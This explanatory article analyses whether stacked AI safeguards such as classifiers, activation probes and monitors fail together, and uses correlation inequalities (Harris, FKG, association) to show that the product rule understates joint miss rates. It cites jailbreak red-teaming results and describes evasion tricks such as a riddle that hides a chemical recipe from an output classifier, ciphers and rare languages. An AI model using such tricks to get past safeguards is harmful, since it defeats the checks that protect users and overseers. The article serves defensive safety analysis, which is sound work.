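# Do layered AI safeguards fail together? Positive association and the independence assumption

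## What is assumed when safeguards are stacked?

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. The idea comes from military strategy, and nuclear engineers have long relied on it. AI developers now use it too, because no known method makes a model refuse every harmful request. They add filters, classifiers and monitors, and expect each to stop some of what the others let through.

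How much protection stacked safeguards provide depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose two filters each let through one harmful request in ten. If their failures are independent, about one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. If they fail on exactly the same requests, one in ten does, and the second filter adds nothing. The lower figure comes from multiplying the two failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. A family of probability theorems, the earliest from 1960, gives conditions under which failures coincide at least as often as multiplication predicts. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often AI safeguards fail together.

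### The layers around a model

A developer can intervene at several points when a chatbot handles a request. If a user asks for working code to break into a company's network, an input filter checks the prompt before the model answers. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into harmless and harmful. If it lets the prompt through, the model may still refuse because of its refusal training, in which engineers reward it for declining dangerous requests and train it against known attacks.

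An activation probe uses a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or a piece of one). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes probes that convert a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

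An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and attackers can fool one that sees only the answer. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the user poses a riddle in which "sun's fire" and "sea's gift" stand for the ingredients of hydrochloric acid, and the reply looks merely whimsical to anyone who has not seen the riddle. The company's engineers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. In their tests, this single classifier did better than the pair it replaced, which suggests that the number of layers is a poor guide to a system's strength. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against an input classifier plus an output classifier, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier alone. The second rate is less than half the first, though two vulnerabilities are too few to make the ratio precise.

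A monitor sits behind all of these safeguards and searches across many conversations for patterns that no single message shows. It often works after the fact, so it usually leads to a closed account rather than a blocked answer.

Every layer can miss a harmful request or raise a false alarm by stopping a harmless one, and developers can often reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a trade-off. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Layering seems to soften this trade-off. If layers err independently, their miss rates multiply, while their false-alarm rates only roughly add. For example, two layers that each miss 10% of harmful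 requests and stop 1% of harmless ones would together miss 1% and stop about 2%. This difference is largely why several moderate layers seem preferable to one very strict layer.

Multiplying independent miss rates gives the overall miss rate only for a stack, where a harmful request succeeds if and only if every layer misses it. Some classifiers are instead arranged in a cascade. To save computing costs, Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a lightweight classifier and pass only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total, to a stronger one. The system refuses only exchanges that both classifiers flag, so a harmful exchange gets through if either misses it. If each stage missed 10% independently, the cascade would miss 19%, whereas a stack would miss 1%. The designers therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections. A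 cascade used within a stack counts as one layer.

### How developers and official bodies put the case

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, includes independence in its definition of defence in depth. Its glossary defines the term as "multiple layers of independent safeguards", so that others remain if one fails. The report compares this to protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together substantially cut the risk of infection.

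The word "independent" can have two meanings here. An engineer may call two safeguards independent because different teams built them or because they share no component. Two safeguards are statistically independent only if one missing a request does not change the chance that the other misses it. Even filters written by strangers can fail that test if some requests are hard to recognise. The definition does not specify which meaning is intended.

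A few months earlier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) made a weaker claim in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. They described layers across a product's whole life, from training and deployment to monitoring after release and the resilience of society at large, and argued that "if one safeguard fails the others may still succeed". This is true unless the safeguards always fail together. It justifies adding a second layer, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how often both will fail.

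Developers make similar arguments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied a new family of models, describes "a safety stack that is more than the sum of its parts": refusal training, activation classifiers that can interrupt an answer, scanning of certain conversations, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It adds that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that an attacker who completes one will still meet a barrier further along. This claim rightly addresses how the remaining safeguards behave once an earlier one has failed, but the company's summary doesn't give the rate at which they stop the attacker. The card's test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) runs on the model without its production safeguards and, by OpenAI's description, measures one layer of the stack.

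Anthropic likewise concedes that no mechanism is a perfect defence alone but maintains that together they make the model "very difficult to misuse". Neither company's passage mentions independence, but both rely on a similar assumption, since a combination of safeguards can be much stronger than its members only if they mostly fail on different requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, calls this kind of reasoning an "ensemble argument". Cunningham and colleagues come closer to evidence when they report that activation probes "appear to capture complementary signals" to those of external classifiers, so that the two together can be more robust than either alone. But "complementary" means only that the overlap is incomplete, so two complementary layers can still fail together far more often than they would by chance.

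Writers who multiply failure probabilities tend to state the independence assumption openly and then doubt it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss methods for making the model itself safe, where the same arithmetic applies. They imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with a probability of one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, which is a billion times higher.

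Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use more modest numbers in their textbook, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They complain, "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and work through an invented example. The model refuses 60% of a certain kind of attack, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, gets through. They regard multiplication as the right starting point but list ways it can give the wrong answer. Layers from the same model family can fall for the same input, and two classifiers that cannot parse Telugu in Latin script will both let it through. OscarD (2025), in the forum essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives the everyday example of alarms, cameras and digital locks that share one power supply.

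### The product rule and its missing term

In probability theory an event is something that either happens or does not on a given trial, and that has a probability. Here each trial is a harmful request picked at random from some stated population of such requests, and the events of interest are misses. Let X₁ equal 1 if layer 1 misses the request and 0 if it stops it, define X₂ in the same way for layer 2, and call the two miss rates p₁ and p₂. Whatever the layers are like,

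P(both miss) = P(layer 1 misses) × P(layer 2 misses, given that layer 1 missed).

The two misses are independent if layer 2 misses the same share of the harmful requests that got past layer 1 as it does of all harmful requests. The joint miss rate is then p₁p₂. For any number of layers whose misses are mutually independent, it is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which is called the product rule. The doubtful step is using layer 2's miss rate on all harmful requests in place of its miss rate on those that layer 1 let through. A test of layer 2 alone can supply the first rate, but the second requires testing both layers on the same requests.

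Covariance measures the resulting error. The covariance of two random quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 exactly when both layers miss, so for misses

Cov(X₁, X₂) = P(both miss) − p₁p₂.

The size of a covariance depends on how common the misses are. To get a measure on a fixed scale, statisticians divide it by the two standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). The result is φ (phi), the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to misses. It cannot exceed 1, and it is 0 under independence. Rearranging the definition gives

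P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

This equation is exact for any two layers. The product rule is its first term, so applying the rule assumes that φ is zero.

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ, where φ is the correlation between their misses.

| φ | Both layers miss | Layer 2's miss rate on requests that layer 1 missed | Coupling ratio (true joint rate ÷ product rule) |
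|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.55% | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10 |

A correlation of 0.3 between two safeguards' misses nearly quadruples the number of harmful requests that get through, compared with independence. Because misses are rare, the product rule predicts a joint miss rate of only 0.01. Correlation adds φ times 0.09, which is 0.027 here and brings the total to 0.037, so even a weak tendency to fail together can add more joint misses than the product rule predicts in total.

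If a third layer also misses 10% of requests, the product rule gives a 0.1% chance that all three miss. The two-layer equation does not extend to three layers, because the three pairwise correlations do not determine how often all three miss the same request. Even when every pair is independent (φ = 0), all three layers can miss together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of requests, and the upper end is ten times the product rule's figure.

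In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tests stacks of checks on the actions of AI agents and observes that such stacks are "justified by a multiplication argument". The argument's prediction was nearly right for a set of fixed rules paired with an AI judge, but almost five times too optimistic for two AI judges.

Measuring how often layers miss the same request is laborious. If each layer independently misses 10% of harmful requests, a test with 1,000 of them should produce about ten joint misses for two layers and about one for three. We therefore learn less from a test of a given size as the stack gets better. It would help to know at least whether the layers' failures are positively or negatively associated without counting joint misses.

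The sign of φ determines whether the product rule underestimates or overestimates the stack's miss rate. If φ is positive, a developer who multiplies the layers' miss rates and reports 1% has a stack that misses more than that, up to 10% in the running example. If φ is negative, the stack is safer than its developer believes, and the harm is perhaps an unnecessary layer and its false alarms. The possible errors also differ greatly in size, because the true joint miss rate can be nine percentage points above 1% but only one point below it. That lower limit means φ for two 10% layers cannot go below −0.11.

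If a theorem showed, from facts about how the layers work, that their failures are positively associated, the true joint miss rate would be at least p₁p₂. The product rule would then give a lower bound rather than an estimate, so a developer could treat p₁p₂ as the best case. Any claim of 1% for the running example would need evidence that the layers fail independently.

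## What do the Harris, FKG and Esary–Proschan–Walkup theorems prove?

The earliest of these theorems came from percolation theory, which models a porous material as a grid whose edges are independently open or closed at random. The model is used to study whether fluid can travel arbitrarily far along the open edges. Harris (1960), in *A lower bound for the critical probability in a certain percolation process*, proved a lemma about events such as "an open path joins these two points", which opening another edge can make true but never false. For any two such events, the probability that both happen is at least the product of their individual probabilities.

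Misses can have the same structure. Suppose a harmful request may use a rare language, a cipher or a fictional framing, each independently of the others. Layer 1 misses requests that use a rare language or a cipher, and layer 2 misses those that use a cipher or a fictional framing. Adding a feature never makes a layer stop a request it would otherwise have missed. If each feature occurs in 5.13% of requests, each layer misses 10% of them, and the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 1%. But both layers miss every request that uses a cipher and every request that combines a rare language with a fictional framing, which together make up 5.4% of requests.

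### Harris's inequality

A function of several inputs is increasing if raising one input, while the others stay fixed, never lowers its value. Write E for the mean of a random quantity. If f and g are increasing functions of independent random variables x₁, …, xₙ, then

E[fg] ≥ E[f] E[g],

or equivalently Cov(f, g) ≥ 0. This is Harris's inequality. The variables need not have the same distribution, and they can take more than two values. The course notes *Correlation Inequalities* give a short proof by induction on the number of variables.

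Start with a single variable. Draw two values x and y independently from its distribution. If x is the larger, then f(x) ≥ f(y) and g(x) ≥ g(y). If y is the larger, both inequalities reverse. In either case the two differences never have opposite signs, so

(f(x) − f(y))(g(x) − g(y)) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out gives f(x)g(x) + f(y)g(y) − f(x)g(y) − f(y)g(x). The first two terms each have mean E[fg], and the last two each have mean −E[f]E[g] because x and y are independent. The whole expression therefore has mean 2E[fg] − 2E[f]E[g], which cannot be negative. This case is called Chebyshev's inequality.

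Now suppose the result holds for n − 1 variables. Fix x₁ at some value t, and let f₁(t) and g₁(t) be the means of f and g over the remaining variables. With x₁ fixed, f and g are increasing functions of n − 1 independent variables, so the mean of fg given x₁ = t is at least f₁(t)g₁(t). Averaging over t gives E[fg] ≥ E[f₁g₁]. Since f₁ and g₁ are increasing functions of one variable, the first case applies to them:

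E[f₁g₁] ≥ E[f₁] E[g₁] = E[f] E[g].

The proof needs independence to show that f₁ is increasing. Raising t never lowers f for any fixed setting of the other variables, and because of independence, the distribution of those variables doesn't change with t. If a high x₁ tended to go with a low x₂, the mean of f could fall as t rose, and the argument would fail.

If f and g equal 1 when increasing events A and B happen, respectively, and 0 otherwise, the inequality becomes P(A and B) ≥ P(A)P(B). It also holds for two decreasing events, meaning events that raising an input can make false but never true. If one event is increasing and the other is decreasing, the inequality reverses. For example, adding links to a random network can connect it but can also make it impossible to draw without crossings, so knowing that the network is connected does not raise the probability that it can be drawn without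 crossings. Likewise, a feature that defeats one layer but alerts another can make the two layers miss together less often than independence predicts.

### The lattice condition

The atoms in a magnet are not independent, because each tends to point the same way as its neighbours. Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre (1971), in *Correlation Inequalities on Some Partially Ordered Sets*, proved a theorem that covers both Harris's lemma and an inequality that physicists had found for magnets. Their theorem replaces independence with a condition on the joint distribution μ, which gives the probability of every possible list of results.

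For three layers, the list 110 means that layers 1 and 2 miss a request and layer 3 stops it. Given two lists x and y, the list x∨y takes the larger entry at each position and x∧y takes the smaller. Thus 110 ∨ 011 = 111, and 110 ∧ 011 = 010. The lattice condition is

μ(x∨y) μ(x∧y) ≥ μ(x) μ(y) for all lists x and y.

The FKG theorem states that if μ satisfies this condition, any two increasing functions of the results have non-negative covariance. When the results are independent, the two sides of the condition are equal, because each layer contributes the same two factors to both. Harris's inequality for binary variables is therefore a special case of the FKG theorem.

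With two layers, the only choice that tells us anything is x = 10 and y = 01. The condition becomes μ(11)μ(00) ≥ μ(10)μ(01), so the results on which the layers agree must outweigh those on which they differ. With three layers, the lists 110 and 011 give

μ(111) μ(010) ≥ μ(110) μ(011).

Layer 2 misses in all four lists, so the inequality is the two-layer condition for layers 1 and 3, restricted to the requests that layer 2 misses. Fallat, Lauritzen and colleagues (2015) report a general version in *Total positivity in Markov structures*. If every list has positive probability, the lattice condition holds if every pair of layers is non-negatively correlated for each fixed combination of the other layers' results.

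The condition does not limit how often each layer misses. Suppose log μ is a constant plus one term for every layer that misses and one term for every pair of layers that both miss. Fortuin and colleagues show that μ then meets the condition exactly when no pair term is negative. The single-layer terms can take any value, so μ can meet the condition even if one layer is very strong and another very weak.

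The condition is still demanding when nothing else is known about the variables. Fallat and colleagues drew 100,000 correlation matrices at random for normally distributed variables. The condition held for 5,004 of the matrices with three variables, 90 with four, and none with five. Real data have more structure than random matrices, and they also found that imposing some conditional independence makes the condition much easier to meet. If two of three normal variables are independent given the third, a quarter of the possible distributions satisfy it.

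### A proof that reduces FKG to Harris

*A strong FKG inequality for multiple events* (Gladkov, 2023) gives a short proof, taken from the mathematician Jeff Kahn, that constructs the dependent outcomes from independent random numbers.

We can generate the layers' results one at a time. For each layer i, we independently draw a random number Zᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. We record a stop if Zᵢ is below the probability that layer i stops the request given the results of layers 1 to i − 1, and a miss otherwise. The list of results then has distribution μ. If each result is an increasing function of Z₁, …, Zₙ, then so is any increasing function of the results, and Harris's inequality completes the proof.

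It remains to show that a miss by an earlier layer never makes a later miss less likely. Let a and b be two lists of earlier results, where b has a miss wherever a does. Apply the lattice condition to the lists (a, 1) and (b, 0), where the last entry is the result of layer i. Their maximum is (b, 1) and their minimum is (a, 0), so

μ(b,1) μ(a,0) ≥ μ(a,1) μ(b,0).

Dividing by μ(a,0)μ(b,0) shows that the odds of a miss after b are at least the odds after a. If either divisor is zero, a limiting argument or a separate check covers the case. This step applies the lattice condition to the first i layers alone, which is valid because, as Fallat and colleagues note, a distribution that satisfies the condition still does so after some of its variables are dropped.

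Fortuin and colleagues' original proof is closer to Harris's induction. They split the possible lists by the value of one variable and use the lattice condition, where Harris used independence, to show that the mean of f is at least as high when that variable is 1 as when it is 0.

A third proof uses the four functions theorem of Ahlswede and Daykin. Chan and Pak (2026) state it in *Equality conditions for correlation inequalities* for four non-negative functions a, b, c and d. If a(x)b(y) ≤ c(x∨y)d(x∧y) for all x and y, then the sum of a times the sum of b is at most the sum of c times the sum of d. FKG for non-negative increasing f and g follows by setting a = fμ, b = gμ, c = fgμ and d = μ. These functions satisfy the theorem's condition because f(x) ≤ f(x∨y) and g(y) ≤ g(x∨y), and the lattice condition gives μ(x)μ(y) ≤ μ(x∨y)μ(x∧y). The theorem then gives E[f]E[g] ≤ E[fg]. Adding a constant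 to f or g doesn't change their covariance, so the result extends to functions with negative values. The Archive of Formal Proofs contains a computer-checked proof of the four functions theorem in *Theory Negative_Association_FKG_Inequality*.

### Association and its closure rules

Checking the lattice condition directly requires the full joint distribution, which for ten layers has 1,024 entries. Esary, Proschan and Walkup had already developed a more convenient approach at Boeing, where they studied the reliability of systems whose parts break down and get repaired. Their research report, which appeared under the names Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, preceded a journal paper, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). They call random variables T₁, …, Tₙ associated if

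Cov(f(T₁, …, Tₙ), g(T₁, …, Tₙ)) ≥ 0

for every two increasing functions f and g whose covariance exists. Later authors often say "positively associated". Harris's inequality and the FKG theorem each give a sufficient condition for this property.

The definition is hard to check directly because there are so many increasing functions. Esary and colleagues therefore supply rules for building associated variables from simpler ones:

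- A single random variable is associated. This is the one-variable case of Harris's proof.
- Any subset of a set of associated variables is associated, since a function of the subset is also a function of the whole set.
- If two sets of associated variables are independent of each other, their union is associated.
- Increasing functions of associated variables are associated.

To prove the rule about unions, let S and T be the two sets. The covariance of f and g equals the mean over S of their covariance with S fixed, plus the covariance of their means over T. The first term is non-negative because T is associated, and the second because those means are increasing functions of S, which is also associated. Adding single variables one at a time then shows that independent variables are associated, which is Harris's inequality again.

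The rule about increasing functions holds because an increasing function of increasing functions is itself increasing. It is the most useful of the four for safeguards. In the cipher example, the features are independent and therefore associated, and each layer's miss is an increasing function of them, so the misses are associated too. We can conclude this without knowing their joint distribution. The rule also applies when cut-offs change. Many classifiers score how harmless a request looks and miss a harmful one when its score exceeds a cut-off. If the scores of several classifiers are associated, their misses are associated at every choice of cut-offs. Knowing only that the misses have a non-negative correlation at one choice of cut-offs does not guarantee the same at another.

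Anyone with data on the joint results can test for association with fewer checks than the definition suggests. Esary and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider increasing functions that take only the values 0 and 1. For three layers, Fortuin and colleagues reduce the task to checking that nine covariances are non-negative. These are the covariances of each layer's miss with a miss by each other layer, with the event that both other layers miss, and with the event that at least one of them misses.

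### Opposite effects on misses and false alarms

Suppose the misses X₁, …, Xₙ of n layers are associated, with miss rates p₁, …, pₙ. X₁ is an increasing function of the misses, and so is the product X₂X₃⋯Xₙ, which equals 1 only if all the other layers miss. Their covariance is non-negative, so the probability that all n layers miss is at least p₁ times the probability that layers 2 to n all miss. Repeating the step for the remaining layers gives

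P(all n layers miss) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Three associated layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests therefore miss at least 0.1% together.

The second consequence concerns the chance that at least one of several events happens. If X₁, …, Xₙ are associated, then so are 1 − X₁, …, 1 − Xₙ, because changing the direction of both functions in a covariance leaves its sign alone. Applying the product inequality to these variables shows that the probability of none of the events is at least (1 − p₁)⋯(1 − pₙ). Hence

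P(at least one event) ≤ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯(1 − pₙ).

False alarms follow this second inequality, because a stack stops a harmless request if any one of its layers does. If the layers' false alarms are associated, the stack raises no more of them than it would if they were independent. The misses of a cascade follow the same inequality, because one stage's miss is enough to let a harmful request through. The table compares independence with a correlation of 0.3 for both kinds of error, using two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and stop 1% of harmless ones.

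| Quantity | Independent errors | φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get past a stack | 1% | 3.7% |
| Harmless requests that a stack stops | 1.99% | 1.69% |
| Harmful requests that get past a cascade | 19% | 16.3% |

The correlation that lets more harmful requests past the stack also removes about a seventh of its false alarms, so a developer who assumes independence will tend to overestimate both the stack's protection and its false alarm rate. The two effects need separate evidence because misses involve harmful requests and false alarms involve harmless ones, and association within one population does not imply association within the other.

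Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calls this contrast "dependence duality". Li studies AI agents that classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack, so an error at either step spoils the result. The average correlation between errors at the two steps was 0.298. If each step has a 5% error rate, that correlation lowers the chance of at least one error from 9.75% under independence to 8.33%. If the two steps were instead redundant safeguards, the same correlation would raise the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%, 6.7 times as high. The redundant case is only a calculation, because Li did not build such a system.

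The same reversal explains why association helped reliability engineers. Esary and colleagues wanted a lower bound on the chance that a system keeps working. They listed the minimal sets of parts whose joint failure would bring the system down, and multiplied together each set's probability of avoiding joint failure. The system works only if every set avoids it, so association makes the product a lower bound. For a stack of safeguards, the engineer multiplies failure probabilities instead. Association then makes the product a lower bound on the chance that every safeguard fails, which is an optimistic estimate.

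### From the strongest condition to the weakest

The lattice condition implies that the misses are increasing functions of independent variables, by the earlier construction with Z₁, …, Zₙ. This makes the misses associated. Association implies both the joint miss inequality and φ ≥ 0 for every pair of layers.

For two layers the lattice condition, association, the joint miss inequality and φ ≥ 0 are all equivalent. The four probabilities μ(11), μ(10), μ(01) and μ(00) add up to 1, and a little algebra gives

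Cov(X₁, X₂) = μ(11) − (μ(11) + μ(10))(μ(11) + μ(01)) = μ(11)μ(00) − μ(10)μ(01).

The covariance is therefore non-negative exactly when the lattice condition holds, and the joint miss inequality for two layers is equivalent to non-negative covariance. These equivalences depend on each result having only two values. Esary and Proschan (1967), in *Relationships Among Some Notions of Bivariate Dependence*, show that several natural definitions of positive dependence agree for two binary variables but differ when the variables can take more values.

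With three layers, the equivalence fails even for binary results. Suppose layers 1 and 2 each miss half of all requests, independently of each other, and layer 3 misses exactly the requests that both of them miss. Let Xᵢ be 1 if layer i misses and 0 otherwise. Then (X₁, X₂, X₃) takes the values 000, 100, 010 and 111, each with probability 1/4. All three results are increasing functions of the independent results X₁ and X₂, so they are associated. But the lattice condition fails for x = 100 and y = 010. Their maximum, 110, never occurs, so the left side is 0 while the right side is 1/16.

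The joint miss inequality still holds in this example, since all three layers miss together on 1/4 of requests, while the product rule gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. But among the requests that layer 3 stops, layers 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.5, although their correlation over all requests is zero. In those stopped requests, the lists 000, 100 and 010 are equally likely, so layers 1 and 2 never miss together. A developer who examined only requests that some other safeguard had stopped could therefore find a negative correlation between two layers even though the stack's misses are positively associated.

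Gladkov gives an example of variables that are associated but do not meet the intermediate condition of being increasing functions of independent variables. Put three letters into three addressed envelopes at random, and let Xᵢ = 1 if letter i goes into the right envelope. Fishburn, Doyle and Shepp had already shown that these variables are associated. Gladkov proves that if three binary variables are increasing functions of independent ones, the probability that none equals 1, times the probability that at least two do, must be at least the sum of P(only i)P(only j) over the three pairs. For the letters, the product is 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18, which is less than the sum, 3 × 1/36 = 1/12, so the condition does not hold. Association between the layers' misses therefore does not prove that they were produced by independent underlying causes that each push every layer towards a miss.

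### Positive pairs, but no joint misses

Checking only pairs of layers can lead to the wrong conclusion about the whole stack. Suppose that three layers all stop a request with probability 0.85, and that each of the three possible pairs misses a request, while the third layer stops it, with probability 0.05. No other result ever occurs. Every layer belongs to two of the pairs, so it misses 10% of requests. Any two layers miss together 5% of the time, five times what the product rule predicts. Their correlation is

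φ = (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.44.

Yet the three layers never all miss the same request, whereas the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.1%. These misses are not associated, because the increasing functions X₁ and X₂X₃ have negative covariance. Their product is always 0, so their covariance is 0 − 0.1 × 0.05 = −0.005.

Such a population would consist of easy requests and requests that defeat exactly two of the three layers. This pattern is artificial, but measuring every miss rate and every pairwise correlation would not rule it out. Li makes the same point with two distributions of three errors. In both, each error has probability 0.5 and each pair occurs together with probability 0.27, which gives a correlation of 0.08. All three errors coincide 4% of the time in one distribution and 27% in the other, compared with 12.5% under independence.

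The distribution with the 27% figure also shows that the joint miss inequality does not imply association. It satisfies the inequality, and its pairwise correlations are all positive, but the probability of at least one error is 0.96. If the variables were associated, that probability could be at most 0.875, its value under independence. A stack could therefore miss more harmful requests than the product rule predicts and, if its false alarms followed the same pattern, also stop more harmless requests than the rule predicts.

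### When the product rule is exact

Associated variables can have zero covariance, since independent variables are associated. Chan and Pak settled in July 2026 which other cases give equality in the FKG theorem, a question that had been open for half a century. They showed that if the lattice condition holds and every list of results has positive probability, then two increasing functions f and g have zero covariance only if the variables split into two independent groups, with f depending on one group and g on the other.

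If the features of a request are independent, the result means that two layers have zero correlation only when they depend on separate features. In the opening example, both layers depend on the cipher, so their misses must be positively correlated. If layer 1 responded only to rare languages and layer 2 only to fictional framing, their misses would be independent. One shared feature is enough to make the correlation positive, provided that it can change each layer's result and that every combination of features sometimes occurs. The probability that both layers miss may still be only slightly higher than the product of their separate miss probabilities.

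Newman's inequality, an older result, applies to layers that are associated but do not satisfy the lattice condition. As stated in *Normal approximation for subgraph counts in age-dependent random connection models* (2025), it bounds the difference between the joint characteristic function of associated variables and the product of their separate ones by a weighted sum of the pairwise covariances. If every covariance is zero, the joint function equals the product, and the variables are independent because a characteristic function is a transform that completely determines a probability distribution.

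If three associated layers each miss 10% of requests and φ = 0 for every pair, their joint miss rate is therefore exactly 0.1%. Without association, it could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, even with φ = 0 for every pair.

Conversely, if no miss rate is zero, the product rule is exact for associated layers only when they are independent, and otherwise it understates the joint miss rate. For any two layers i and j, the joint miss rate is at least P(i and j both miss) times the miss rates of the remaining layers. If the joint miss rate equals the full product, i and j must therefore have zero covariance. This holds for every pair, and because the layers are associated, it makes them all independent.

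### A sign without a size

None of these theorems gives the size of the error. For two layers that each miss 10% of requests, association allows any joint miss rate from 1% to 10%. *Large deviation upper bounds for sums of positively associated indicators* (2014) observes that people who apply probability to positively associated events often tacitly assume that independence gives a good approximation to the chance that none of them occurs. If each event is one layer stopping a request, that chance is the joint miss rate.

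When there are many events, weak dependence between pairs of them can add up to a large error in the approximation, as a result about random networks shows. Suppose a separate fair coin flip for each pair of n people decides whether they know each other. The chance that a given person knows at most n/2 others is slightly above one half, so by Harris's inequality the chance that this is true of everyone is at least (1/2)ⁿ. *Correlation Inequalities* quotes a theorem of Riordan and Selby that the true chance is roughly 0.61ⁿ. The ratio of the true chance to this bound grows by about 22% with each additional person, even though any two people's totals share only one coin flip.

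Esary and colleagues found the same limitation in engineering. Their product bound was close to the true reliability when each part was reasonably reliable and parts failed and were repaired independently, but it was a poor approximation when a single shock could disable two or more parts at once.

Some later theorems quantify the excess. Chan and Pak credit Talagrand with an explicit lower bound on the gap between the two sides of Harris's inequality for fair, independent binary variables. The bound is zero only when the two sides are equal. Using such a bound requires knowing how the layers' results depend on the underlying variables, which a list of miss rates doesn't show.

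Measured pair rates also help bound the joint miss rate, and the bounds are tighter under stronger assumptions. Suppose again that three layers each miss 10% of requests and that every pair misses 5%. With no further assumption, Li's formula for three events gives a joint miss rate between 0% and 5%. If the misses are associated, the joint rate is at least the pair rate times the third layer's miss rate, or 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. If they also satisfy the lattice condition, layers 2 and 3 are non-negatively correlated among the requests that layer 1 misses. Each of them misses half of those requests, so both miss at least a quarter of them, and the joint miss rate is at least 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% that the product rule gives.

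## When do safeguards meet the conditions of the theorems?

The cipher example listed every feature that could get a request past a layer. Nobody can write such a list for a real classifier, but the theorems require much less. They apply if harmful requests vary in some quality that makes every layer more likely to miss them, even if nobody can measure it. Researchers who study redundant software call this quality difficulty. A request may have much more of it when written in a rare language and spread over several messages than when worded plainly in English.

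### A hidden difficulty

Let D be the difficulty of a harmful request picked at random, and let θᵢ(D) be the probability that layer i misses a request of that difficulty. Assume that the layers miss independently among requests of equal difficulty, and that each θᵢ is nondecreasing, meaning no layer does better on harder requests.

Now suppose that layer i draws a number Uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of D and of the other layers' numbers, and misses the request if Uᵢ ≤ θᵢ(D). This happens with probability θᵢ(D), so we can write the miss as

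Xᵢ = 1{Uᵢ ≤ θᵢ(D)},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Raising D can turn a stop into a miss but never a miss into a stop. Raising Uᵢ has the opposite effect, so we replace it with Vᵢ = 1 − Uᵢ, which is also uniform. Every miss is then an increasing function of the independent variables D, V₁, …, Vₙ. By the closure rules the misses are associated, and the joint miss rate is at least the product of the separate ones.

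Even a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same request fits the model if Uᵢ represents details of the request that affect only that layer, such as an unusual phrase missing from its training data.

Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard, and each layer misses 80% of the hard requests and 2.2% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of all harmful requests, as in the running example.

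| | Hard requests | Other requests | All requests | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer misses | 80% | 2.2% | 10% | – |
| Two layers both miss | 64% | 0.05% | 6.4% | 1% |
| Three layers all miss | 51% | 0.001% | 5.1% | 0.1% |

A miss by layer 1 raises the probability that the request is hard from 10% to 80%. Layer 2 therefore misses 64% of the requests that layer 1 misses, and the correlation φ between the two layers' misses is 0.6. After two misses the request is almost certainly hard, so a third layer stops only about a fifth of what remains. Bringing the joint miss rate below the 1% that the product rule predicts for two layers would take eleven such layers in total.

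Within each group of requests the layers are independent. A developer who tested them only on hard requests, or only on the others, would find φ = 0. The correlation appears when the test mixes the two groups, so it depends on the choice of requests as well as on the layers. Similarly, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that the reliability of a single program can vary considerably from one user to another because users make different demands on it.

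### Several features

Real requests vary in more than one way. The proof still works with a list of features in place of D, provided that the features are independent or associated and that no layer gets stronger as any feature rises. We can choose which direction to measure each feature in, but the same choice must meet this condition for every layer.

The condition on the features is easy to overlook. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests use a cipher, another 10% use a rare language, and none use both. Layer 1 misses all the cipher requests and no others, and layer 2 misses all the rare-language requests and no others. Neither feature makes either layer stronger, but the layers never miss the same request because the features are negatively associated. An attacker who needs only one trick per request could produce this pattern.

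If the features are not independent, the lattice condition is one way to check that they are associated, but neither the features nor the misses have to satisfy it.

The layers may also influence one another. If a human reviewer is less careful after learning that a classifier has passed a request, a miss by the classifier raises the reviewer's chance of a miss, as does a higher D. Both misses are still increasing functions of the same independent variables, so they remain associated. They may not if the reviewer instead takes extra care with requests the classifier has passed.

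### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same question decades before AI safeguards existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Engineers hoped that versions written separately would fail independently.

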